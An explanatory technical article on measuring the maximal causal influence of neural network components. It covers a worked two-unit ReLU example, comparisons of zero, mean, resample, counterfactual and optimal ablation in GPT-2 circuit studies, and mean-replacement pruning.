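# Measuring the maximal causal influence of part of a neural network by replacing it and bounding the change in output

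## What maximal influence is and how to compute it in a small network

The maximal influence of a component of a neural network is the largest change in the network's output, over a stated set of inputs, when something simpler replaces the component and the rest of the network stays the same. A component is any part of the computation chosen for study, which could be a single neuron, a whole layer, an attention head (which moves information between words in a language model), or a set of these. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by working out what its parts compute. Researchers in this field usually test whether a part matters by removing it and measuring how the output changes, and they tend to report the average change over a sample of inputs. Maximal influence comes from the same experiment but records the largest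 change, because a replacement that has little effect on average can still change the output a lot on some inputs.

### A network as a causal model

A network without feedback loops is a graph of computations in which each step takes numbers from earlier steps and passes its result on. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂)

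X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations (the intermediate results) and Y is the output. In a structural causal model, these equations have a direction: each one sets the value of one variable from the values of others. An intervention replaces one equation with another. For example, if we replace f₂ with a different function, H₁ stays the same, H₂ takes a new value, and f₃ computes the output from that value as before. The network is not retrained after the change, so the weights inside f₁ and f₃ stay fixed. Since the network contains no randomness, the input and the intervention together determine the output.

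A neuron's activation can rise and fall with the output merely because both depend on the input. Observation alone can't distinguish this from a case where the neuron drives the output, but replacing the neuron's equation can. Causal models of the weather or an economy have the same form, but modellers have to guess at the equations and can rarely intervene. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, we can measure and set every variable in a neural network exactly.

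Geiger and colleagues distinguish a hard intervention, which fixes a variable at a constant, from a soft one, which makes it a new function of the other variables. Hard interventions are a special case of soft ones, since a constant is also a function. Ablation, the most common experiment, replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero is the simplest choice, but researchers also use averages and values drawn from other inputs. Patching sets the output to a chosen value. When that value comes from a different input, as it often does, patching is also called an interchange intervention.

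A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab explains interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers. If the network adds the first two and then the third, the input (1, 3, 5) gives an intermediate sum of 4 and an output of 9, while (4, 5, 6) gives an intermediate sum of 9. Replacing the 4 with that 9 during a run on (1, 3, 5) should change the output to 14. If swapping some hidden state of the real network gives 14, that is evidence that the state holds the intermediate sum. If swaps at a state never change the output for any pair of inputs, the state plays no part in the behaviour. Geiger and colleagues propose to use "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but other authors also use "patching" for ablation, so it is worth checking which replacement value a paper uses.

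Some experiments edit the weights instead of the activations. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) distinguishes patching, which swaps in a value from a second input during a single run, from weight edits, which zero a component or remove a direction from a weight matrix. Both are causal interventions. Editing one layer's weights is a soft intervention because it makes that layer's output a new function of its input.

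### The definition

Write f for the network, C for the component, φ for the thing that takes its place (the substitute) and g for the network that results. Let D be a set of inputs (the domain) and d a measure of how far apart two outputs are. Then the maximal influence is

I(C, φ; D, d) = sup { d(f(x), g(x)) : x in D }

The supremum, written "sup", is the smallest number that no value in the set exceeds. It equals the maximum if the list of inputs is finite, or if the network and distance are continuous and the input region is closed and bounded.

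The quantity has no settled name. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it in nearly this form and calls it maximal causal influence. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives an older, related measure for causal models, the worst-case distance between two models' states over all permitted interventions and all settings of the outside variables. This distance becomes the formula above when the two models are f and g, the outside settings are the inputs, no further intervention is permitted, and only the output is compared.

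A figure for maximal influence means little unless the reader knows all four things in the brackets. The distance d is the absolute difference when the output is a single number. For a language model, it might be the difference between two logits (the raw scores the network gives possible answers before converting them into probabilities) or the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the distance open because two researchers with the same data may care about different features of it, and each should give more weight to the features that interest them. Geiger and colleagues leave the summary open as well, so the maximum and the average are both options in their scheme.

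The domain may be a finite list or a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given image. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that researchers found several well-known mechanisms in language models by examining single inputs, and proposes a way to extend such a finding to a whole neighbourhood of the input. The component and the substitute must be specified just as carefully as the domain, as a network small enough to work out by hand shows.

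### A network with two units

A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take the network

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

with x anywhere from 0 to 2. Up to x = 1 the second unit is off and y = x. Beyond that point the second unit gives x − 1, and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The graph is a tent that climbs from 0 to 1 and comes down to 0 again.

The component is the second unit, with output h(x) = ReLU(x − 1). The network multiplies h by −2 before adding it in, so replacing h with φ changes the output by 2·|h(x) − φ(x)|. If φ is zero, the edited network is y = x. It agrees with the original up to x = 1, after which the gap grows to 2 at x = 2, where the original gives 0 and the edited network gives 2. The other rows of the table are computed the same way. The averages assume x is uniformly distributed over the domain, and 0.25 is the mean of h under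 that distribution.

| Substitute for the second unit | Edited network | Maximal change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | y = x | 2 | 0.5 |
| The mean, 0.25 | y = x − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5625 |
| The best constant, 0.5 | y = x − 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The affine function x/2 − 0.25 | y = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

We can check the averages using the third row. On the left half of the domain, h is 0, so the change is 1 throughout. On the right half, the change falls from 1 to 0 at x = 1.5 and rises back to 1, so it averages 0.5. The average over the whole domain is therefore 0.75.

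The three constants rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Zero has the smallest average error and the largest maximal error, and 0.5 has the reverse. This is because the median minimizes average absolute error, and the median of h is 0 since the unit is off for half of the inputs. The mean minimizes average squared error, and the midpoint of the range, here 0.5, minimizes maximal error. Which ablation value disturbs the network least therefore depends on how the error is measured.

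Among constants, 0.5 gives the smallest maximal change. Any constant c differs from h by |c| on the left half and by |1 − c| at x = 2. These two differences add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5, and the output changes by twice that. No affine substitute φ brings the maximal change below 0.5. An affine function satisfies φ(0) − 2φ(1) + φ(2) = 0, while h(0) − 2h(1) + h(2) = 1. If φ differed from h by less than 1/4 at each of the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the two sums would differ by less than 1/4 + 2/4 + 1/4 = 1, but they differ by exactly 1. So φ differs from h by at least 1/4 at one of these inputs, and the output there changes by at least 0.5.

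The affine substitute, in the last row of the table, scores best on both measures, but it is the only one of the four that leaves a network whose output does not depend on x. The original output ranges from 0 to 1, so a network that always outputs 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Substituting zero gives a maximal change four times as large, but leaves a network that is exactly right on half of the domain. A maximal influence therefore needs to be compared with the range of the original output. If it is at least half of that range, the edited network could ignore its input entirely.

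The maximal change also depends on the domain. If x can go up to 3, h reaches 2, so the maximal change with zero as the substitute rises from 2 to 4, and with the same affine substitute it rises from 0.5 to 1.5, even though the network is unchanged. Widening the domain cannot lower a maximum, but it can raise or lower an average.

Suppose we instead remove the first unit, again replacing it with zero and letting x range from 0 to 2. The output changes by x, which is at most 2, so each unit on its own has a maximal influence of 2. Removing both units makes the output 0 everywhere, a change of at most 1. Removing the pair changes the output less than removing either unit alone because the units partly cancel each other. The maximal influence of a set of components therefore can't be calculated from the maximal influence of each component alone. The opposite pattern also occurs, when later layers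 compensate for the loss of a component and make it look unimportant.

Average influence has been studied for longer than maximal influence. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) gave axioms for the influence of an internal neuron. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treated the network as a structural causal model and defined the average causal effect of an input neuron as the expected output with the neuron held at a given value, minus a baseline. Because this effect is a difference between two expectations, increases on some inputs can cancel decreases on others. In the two-unit network, the mean substitute produces an average signed change in output of exactly zero, but a worst-case change of 1.5.

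There is also a case for using averages. Beckers and colleagues note that a simplified description is often meant to leave out rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not mean that one corner should be superheated and the rest frozen so that the mean is 70°F. For models with a probability distribution over the outside settings, they therefore define an expected distance and the probability that the distance reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 1.2, that probability in the two-unit network is 20 per cent when the substitute is zero, 7.5 per cent when it is the mean, and 0 per cent for the other two substitutes. If large errors are harmful but tolerable when rare, this may well be the figure to use. However, it requires a distribution that one believes in, and an input chosen to cause trouble does not come from such a distribution.

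### Two variants

So far the substitute has been fixed, but we can also choose it from a class of functions to minimize the maximal influence. For each φ in the class, we find the largest change in output over all inputs, then pick the φ for which that change is smallest. In the two-unit network, the resulting minimum is 1 for constants and 0.5 for affine functions. It is 0 for any class that contains h itself, so the minimum is informative only when the class is too simple to include h. Beckers and colleagues similarly minimize a maximum when they compare a detailed causal model with a coarse one, but they minimize over the ways of matching the outside settings of the two models.

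The other variant lets the patched-in value vary with the input. It takes the largest change in output over every x in the domain and every value v in a permitted set. With interchange interventions, the permitted set consists of the values that the component takes on inputs from the domain. For h those are the numbers from 0 to 1, so the largest value of 2·|h(x) − v| is 2, reached by running x = 2 with the activation from any input below 1, or the reverse. (The average over random pairs of inputs is 2/3.) The maximum of 2 is twice the value of 1 for the best constant. This factor of two holds whenever the component is a single number that enters the output linearly, because the best constant is the midpoint of the component's range, while the worst patch replaces a value at one end of the range with the value at the other.

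This second variant suits claims that a part is irrelevant, since replacing an irrelevant part with any value should leave the output unchanged. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses this idea to define causal importance. It splits a network's weight matrices into small pieces and counts a piece as causally unimportant on an input to the extent that it can be ablated without changing the output. If pieces are wholly unimportant, fully or partially ablating any subset of them must leave the output unchanged. Subsets matter in the two-unit network because removing both units changes the output by 1, but removing only one can change it by 2, so a test that only removed both would miss the larger change.

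There are too many partial ablations to try them all, so the method samples them at random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead choose ablations adversarially, to damage the output as much as possible, and use them to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives some idea of how much a stricter test matters. It searches image classifiers for circuits, which are subsets of components that are supposed to account for a behaviour while the rest are ablated. Of the circuits that passed when the other components were set to zero or to their means, only 33 to 58 per cent still passed when those components could take any value in a continuous region.

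### Lower bounds from tests, upper bounds from proofs

The distance between the outputs of f and g at any input in the domain is a lower bound on the maximal influence, because the maximal influence is the supremum of these distances. With zero in place of the second unit, the change at x = 1.5 is 1, so the maximal influence is at least 1. Testing more inputs can raise this bound. Ten random inputs have a 40 per cent chance of including one above 1.9, where the change exceeds 1.8. A search that follows the slope uphill would reach 2 much sooner, but 2 is still only a lower bound until someone shows that no input gives a larger change.

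Random testing can badly underestimate the maximal influence. Three ReLU units can make a tent of height 1 and width 0.001 that is zero everywhere else. If we add such a tent to the network, somewhere between inputs 0 and 2, and take the three units as the component and zero as the substitute, the maximal influence is 1. The average change is only 0.00025, and a thousand random tests have a 61 per cent chance of finding no change.

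Random tests can estimate an average much more easily than a maximum. Asiaee treats the usual interpretability scores as averages of a number between 0 and 1, over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, and applies standard inequalities to them. The simplest of these inequalities implies that 738 random tests are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the network. Asiaee calls such results certified, but in a statistical sense and for an average. A certified bound on maximal influence is a number proved to be at least as large as the true maximum over the whole domain. Random tests cannot show how large the largest change is, but they can show how common large changes are. For example, if a thousand tests produce no change above some threshold, the share of inputs that would produce one is below about 0.3 per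 cent, again with 95 per cent confidence.

When the domain is a finite list, testing every item proves the maximum. For a continuous region, a proof also needs some fact about how the change behaves between the tested points. With zero as the substitute in the two-unit network, the change never grows faster than 2 per unit of x. Testing at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 gives changes of 0 and 1. Every input in the domain lies within 0.5 of one of these points, so the change is at most 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The maximum is therefore between 1 and 2, and is in fact 2. This method does not scale to large inputs. An image from the standard set of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range into just two parts makes 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes to test.

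We can do better by using the shape of the function. Both f and g consist of straight pieces, so f − g does too, and each straight piece is highest and lowest at its ends. For the affine substitute, f − g equals x − 0.5 up to x = 1 and 1.5 − x after it. Its values at the ends of the pieces, x = 0, 1 and 2, are −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. These three evaluations prove that the maximal influence is exactly 0.5.

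Duan and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. A network that combines affine maps with ReLU units or similar gates is piecewise linear in any number of dimensions, and it stays so if the substitute is piecewise linear. The pieces are polyhedra, and linear programming finds the largest value on each. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of gates, so the procedure avoids listing them all by keeping a lower and an upper bound for each region of the domain. It takes the region where the two bounds are furthest apart, splits it where a gate switches, and computes tighter bounds for the parts. The true value lies between the bounds even if the procedure stops early, and the bounds meet at that value if it runs to the end. The guarantee doesn't cover attention, which multiplies activations together and so isn't piecewise linear. Carrying ranges of values through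 the layers gives upper bounds with less computation, but they are often far too large.

In the same paper, Duan and colleagues test maximal influence on a graph network that classifies the 34 members of a karate club. For each of the 16 channels in the second hidden layer, they computed the largest absolute change that zeroing the channel could cause in any output when every input feature could vary by up to 0.1. Permanently removing the five highest-scoring channels reduced accuracy from 100 to 97.06 per cent, while removing the five lowest-scoring channels left it unchanged. They conclude that the measure separates crucial channels from redundant ones, but the drop in accuracy amounts to one misclassified member out of 34, which is weak evidence for a ranking.

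The upper bounds in that experiment may also be too low. The solver computed them for each region from the linear piece that holds at one point in it, and the paper lists as a limitation that such bounds are not certified unless the region has been resolved into single pieces. In the two-unit network, for example, the original and the version with zero agree exactly at x = 0.5. Extending the piece at that point over the whole domain would give a maximal influence of 0, but the correct value is 2.

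A certified upper bound on the maximum for one substitute φ is also an upper bound on the smallest maximum over the class, because the best substitute in the class does at least as well as φ. A lower bound must hold for every substitute in the class, as the argument from the inputs 0, 1 and 2 did for affine functions. Testing a trained substitute on a sample gives neither bound, because another substitute may have a smaller maximum and an untested input may produce a larger change.

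## Removing components from GPT-2: zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

We could work out by hand the best constant to replace the second unit of the two-unit network. Nobody can do that for a component of a language model, so researchers usually pick a value by rule, such as zero or an average. Much of the evidence on how much the results depend on that value comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Each of its twelve layers has twelve attention heads and one MLP layer (a linear map, a nonlinearity and a second linear map, applied at every position in the text), which gives 156 components to remove.

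The usual test is indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", GPT-2 small predicts "John", the name that appears only once. Researchers generate thousands of such prompts from templates, and these prompts are the domain.

### Five substitutes

Write h(x) for a component's normal output on the prompt x, and f(x; a) for the network's output when we hold the component at the value a. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure a component's importance by the ablation loss gap

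Δ = E[ KL( f(X) ‖ f(X; a) ) ]

This is the expected KL divergence between the predictions of the full and the ablated network, over random prompts X. It has the same four ingredients as maximal influence, but takes an average where maximal influence takes a supremum. The methods differ only in the value a:

- Zero ablation uses a = 0.
- Mean ablation uses a = E[h(X′)], the component's average output over the prompts.
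- Resample ablation uses a = h(X′), where X′ is another prompt, drawn independently of X.
- Counterfactual ablation uses a = h(π(X)), where π(X) is the same prompt with other names in it.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduce, uses the constant a* that makes Δ as small as possible.

There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

Optimal ablation cannot give a larger gap than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and mean ablation insert the same constant for every prompt, and resample ablation inserts a constant chosen at random, independently of the prompt. The gap for a random choice is the average of the gaps for the individual constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The guarantee does not cover counterfactual ablation, because the value it inserts varies with the prompt and may still carry useful information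 about it.

Optimal ablation minimizes the average loss, so its constant can be a poor choice for the worst case. In the two-unit network, the optimal constant under absolute error would be zero, which produced the largest maximal change of the three constants. Under squared error it would be the mean, and Li and Janson show that optimal and mean ablation agree in this way whenever the output is linear in the component.

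### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson argue for the optimal constant on the grounds that Δ mixes two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of prompt information that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the damage caused by information that the inserted value itself carries. That value may resemble the component's output on a different prompt, so that later layers compute the answer to that prompt. It may also conflict with information in the rest of the network, and later layers may then produce nonsense because such a combination never occurred in training.

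Suppose a classifier has only two inputs, gives the right label probability 1 on each, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component, it should give each label probability 0.5, and the KL divergence from its original output is log 2, or about 0.69. If we insert the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label probability 1, and the KL divergence is infinite.

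Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the component carried about the particular prompt. Li and Janson therefore conclude that any excess over the gap from optimal ablation comes entirely from spoofing. They concede that even the optimal constant may cause spoofing, since a component that always carries strong information may have no neutral value.

They measured all 156 components of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task:

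| Substitute | Mean Δ over components | Optimal Δ as a share of this Δ (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If the argument about spoofing is right, nearly 90 per cent of the damage that zero ablation shows for the median component has nothing to do with the information in it. Zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation. The small gaps in the last row are weak evidence for the method, because the proof guarantees them for every comparison except the counterfactual one. The method's rank correlation of 0.907 with counterfactual ablation is better evidence, because nothing in the method forces the two rankings to agree.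 Counterfactual ablation was already the most popular choice for tasks of this kind, but it needs pairs of prompts that line up word for word. "Paris is a city in" and "Paris is not a city in" don't line up, because the extra word shifts everything after it.

For the median component, the gap from counterfactual ablation is only about an eighth larger than the gap from optimal ablation, but its mean gap is more than eight times as large. Almost all of the difference in means must come from at most half of the components.

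### Circuits and stored facts

The choice of substitute also affects which circuits researchers find. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, counting each input to an attention head separately. Li and Janson searched for small sets of these connections that reproduce the full network's predictions when a substitute replaces what the other connections carry. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, the gap between the circuit's predictions and the full network's was 32 per cent lower with optimal constants than with counterfactual values, 62 per cent lower than with means and 88 per cent lower than with resampled values. The optimal constants did better than the means even though each constant was the same at every position in the text, while the means varied by position.

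A learned constant might let the network do the task using parts that normally play no role in it. To check this, Li and Janson drew random circuits of 400 to 500 connections and briefly trained constants for them. The gap averaged 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a circuit found by search, so constants alone do not produce the behaviour. They still list the activation of unused mechanisms as a limitation.

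Li and Janson also compared the search results with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under the other substitutes, the search found smaller circuits with gaps 84 to 85 per cent below that of the hand-made indirect-object circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29 per cent better. They think this suggests that the other methods overstate the damage, since the hand-made circuit came from a detailed study of the network and presumably contains the important parts.

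Their other experiment concerned facts stored in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of the model, which completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris". Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find the layers that carry such a fact. The method adds random noise to the representation of the subject, which makes the right answer less likely, then restores the normal output of a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Li and Janson replaced the noise with a learned constant. On test prompts, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6 to 12.3 per cent, and the constant lowered it to 8.7 per cent.

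With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6 per cent of the loss. With noise, no window of five layers recovered more than 20.2 per cent. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 per cent with the constant, compared with 7.0 per cent with noise. The effect is therefore concentrated in fewer layers than it appeared to be with noise.

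The conclusion by Meng and colleagues that singled out the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token (a token is a word or part of a word) also looks weaker. With noise, restoring five MLP layers at that token alone recovered 19.3 per cent, more than half of the 33.8 per cent recovered by restoring them at every token of the subject. With the constant, the figures were 11.1 and 35.2 per cent, so the subject's earlier tokens seem to matter more than people had thought. However, nobody knows where these facts are truly located, so a more sharply localized result may not be more accurate.

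### How the scores of published circuits move

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices researchers make when they score a circuit's faithfulness (how closely it reproduces the full network's output). They decide how finely to divide the network, whether to replace whole components or single connections, which value to insert, and at which positions in the text. They also decide whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier papers it compares made the same six choices.

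They varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit, a set of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified by hand in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues published a score of 87 per cent for this circuit. To calculate it, they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, averaged the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one over prompts, and divided by the same average for the full network.

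Cutting single connections instead of whole components raised the score, and the median score was well above 100 per cent in the version that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Inserting resampled values instead of means lowered the score, as did ablating at every position instead of only those the circuit specifies. The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means, and it was higher for one order of the names than for the other.

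The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another in the full network, and 3 and 1 in the circuit. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. The ratios for the two prompts are 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit too.

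Other circuits were just as sensitive. One, in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With resampled values, the circuit never gave the right answer, because each value came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and pushed the answer towards that sport. This looks like a clear case of spoofing, because mean-ablating the whole model still leaves accuracy at about 33 per cent, the level of random guessing.

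Spoofing is only part of the explanation, because different substitutes also test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program instead of trained. At each position, the program computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which inserts identical positions. Three search algorithms based on resampling seemed to make mistakes when judged against the zero-ablation circuit, but made none when judged against the resampling one. Similarly, zero ablation in GPT-2 tests for whatever makes the network output a name at all, whereas mean ablation holds that fixed and tests how the network picks the name.

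Later work has found the same sensitivity in newer models. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for completing Python documentation, found with counterfactual values, had an accuracy of 0.00 under mean ablation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B kept 0.92. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of the components where a circuit's connections start, instead of only the connections in the circuit. The substitute also affects how often researchers miss "backup" heads, which take over when others fail. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing one head at a time detected them with a score of 0.60 for zero ablation and 0.75 for mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance.

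### Optimal ablation in a shared benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested methods of finding circuits on a common set of tasks and models. Faithfulness is defined as 0 for a network with everything ablated and 1 for the full network. The benchmark measures it for circuits of ten sizes and scores each method by the area between the resulting curve and 1, so lower is better. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with optimal constants scored 0.30, those found with means 0.29 and those found with counterfactual values 0.03. Random circuits scored 0.75. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, optimal constants did better than means (0.11 against 0.21), but counterfactual values did best (0.07).

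This is a poor result for optimal ablation, though the comparison favours counterfactual values because the benchmark also uses them to evaluate every circuit. Mueller and colleagues also fitted the constants in advance, whereas Li and Janson learned them together with the circuit, and they found that optimal ablation needed too much compute for the larger models. One of their tests avoids this bias towards counterfactual values by training a model to implement a known circuit and checking whether each method finds the right connections. Means scored 0.78 out of 1, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73.

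The two sides also disagree about what makes a good substitute. Mueller and colleagues cite the argument that the component would actually produce a counterfactual value, but may not produce a fitted constant. Li and Janson would reply that a realistic value can still spoof, as it does in the two-input classifier.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the benchmark. The gains came from combining several importance scores and selecting connections more carefully. Evaluation still used counterfactual values. On a second measure, which is higher for circuits that do the task well, optimal constants scored 0.95 on GPT-2 small and means scored 0.29, but the two were level on Qwen-2.5.

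No single substitute has become standard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value but uses it for the main experiments, then repeats them with mean values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean values by arguing that they lead to more complete circuits than patching.

### From an average to a maximum

All of these scores estimate averages. The maximal influence must be at least the average Δ, but Δ puts no upper limit on it. Δ does limit how common large changes can be, because KL divergence is never negative. If Δ is 0.0035, at most 0.35 per cent of prompts can have a divergence of 1 or more.

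Scores that can go up as well as down give less information, because changes on different prompts can cancel in the average. Suppose a network gives the right name probability 0.9 on one prompt and 0.6 on another, and an ablation swaps these probabilities. The average loss against the correct answers stays the same, although the average KL divergence between the original and ablated predictions is 0.27. Li and Janson avoid this problem by comparing the ablated network with the original network instead of with the correct answers. Ratios of average logit differences still have this problem and remain in use, for example in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

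Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well. This would need no new runs, but it would require a suitable measure. On a few prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the logit difference, because the full network's own difference, which is the denominator, was close to zero. The maximum of that ratio would therefore mostly identify prompts where GPT-2 gives the two names nearly equal logits.

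*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examines the 884 prompts out of 100,000 that GPT-2 small gets wrong. With mean ablation, the hand-made circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 and gives the same answer as GPT-2 on 99.5 per cent of the prompts that GPT-2 gets right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it gets wrong. With optimal constants, faithfulness is 0.906 and agreement on the prompts GPT-2 gets wrong falls to 10.0 per cent. The ablation therefore reverses GPT-2's answer on about 800 prompts that hardly affect the average. A small change in the logits can cause a reversal, because the two names may have had nearly equal logits. But when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equally large margins, the circuit still reproduced the wrong ones less often.

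They then restored some of the attention heads that the circuit leaves out, at 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which GPT-2 gets wrong, this raised the share of GPT-2's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14 to 75 per cent. The circuit matched 137 more of GPT-2's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement rose by only 0.12 percentage points, even though the restored heads account for most of GPT-2's mistakes on this task. This result also weakens Li and Janson's argument from the hand-made circuit, which assumed that the circuit already contained the important parts.

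Whether the omission matters depends on what one wants to explain. The errors make up less than 1 per cent of the prompts, so someone who wants to know how GPT-2 usually finds the right name can reasonably leave them out. A circuit that had to reproduce every answer would be larger and harder to understand. When Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half of the total weight in one search method, agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. Someone who wants to know why GPT-2 sometimes picks the wrong name needs the agreement on the 884 errors rather than the average over all 100,000 prompts.

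## Replacing hidden units with constants or affine functions

Mean ablation can also shrink a network. Once a hidden unit always has the same value, the network no longer needs to compute it, so engineers can delete it permanently. This is a form of structured pruning, which removes whole units instead of single weights. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces each of some chosen units in one layer of a trained network with a constant or an affine function of the units that remain. The result is both a smaller network, which we can judge by its accuracy, and a simplified causal model of the original, so we can check whether the two respond to interventions in the same way.

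### Folding a unit into the next layer

Suppose the next layer computes

u = Σₖ wₖaₖ + b

where aₖ is the activation of unit k, wₖ is the vector of its outgoing weights and b is the bias. If we hold unit j at a constant c, this becomes

u = Σₖ≠ⱼ wₖaₖ + (b + c·wⱼ)

The last bracket does not depend on the input, so it can serve as the new bias, and we can delete unit j along with all its weights. An affine substitute β + Σₖ≠ⱼ θₖaₖ gives

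u = Σₖ≠ⱼ (wₖ + θₖwⱼ)aₖ + (b + β·wⱼ)

Here each remaining unit's outgoing weights gain a share of the deleted unit's outgoing weights. Both steps are exact as long as the deleted unit feeds only into affine maps, so the smaller network has the same output as the intervened network on every input. The maximal influence of the deleted units is then the largest gap between the outputs of two ordinary networks, the original and the smaller one.

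In the two-unit network y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), x runs from 0 to 2, so the first unit's activation equals x. The best affine substitute for the second unit, x/2 − 0.25, is therefore an affine function of the first unit's activation. Making this replacement changes the first unit's outgoing weight from 1 to 1 + ½·(−2) = 0 and the output bias from 0 to −0.25·(−2) = 0.5, so the resulting network always outputs 0.5.

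The choice of constant can greatly affect the network's accuracy. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, removed the half of the hidden units whose activations varied least from the MLP layers of DeiT-Base, a transformer that classifies photographs. Accuracy fell from 81.73 per cent to 66.40 per cent when they replaced each removed unit with its mean activation by folding the means into the biases, and to 26.04 per cent when they deleted the units, which is equivalent to zero ablation.

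### Which units to replace

Trying every set of units would take far too long, so pruning methods rank units by a cheap score. Asiaee derives one from a second-order expansion of the loss. Take a single unit with activation aₛ on sample s, and let gₛ and hₛ be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to that activation. Replacing aₛ with c changes the loss by approximately

gₛ(c − aₛ) + ½hₛ(c − aₛ)²

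The average of this over the samples is the replacement risk. It is quadratic in c, so we can set its derivative to zero and solve for the best constant:

c* = (Σ hₛaₛ − Σ gₛ) / Σ hₛ

This requires Σ hₛ to be positive. The first part is a weighted mean that gives most weight to samples where the loss curves sharply, and the second part corrects for the slope of the loss. If every gₛ is zero and every hₛ equals α, then c* is the ordinary mean and the risk is α/2 times the variance of the activation. Ranking units by variance, as Berisha and colleagues do, therefore minimizes the replacement risk under these two conditions. The slopes may well be close to zero in a well-trained network. Equal curvature is natural for squared error but harder to justify for the usual classification losses.

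We can avoid both conditions by measuring the change in the logits instead of the loss. In the last hidden layer, replacing a with c moves the logits by wⱼ(c − a). The average squared distance is

E[‖wⱼ‖²(c − a)²] = ‖wⱼ‖² · (Var(a) + (c − E[a])²)

The mean is again the best constant, and it leaves a distortion of Var(a)·‖wⱼ‖², the variance times the squared norm of the outgoing weights. Asiaee ranks units by this product, which we can call the logit score. The score predates the derivation. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used it to prune LLaMA models in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, and *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) adopts their criterion.

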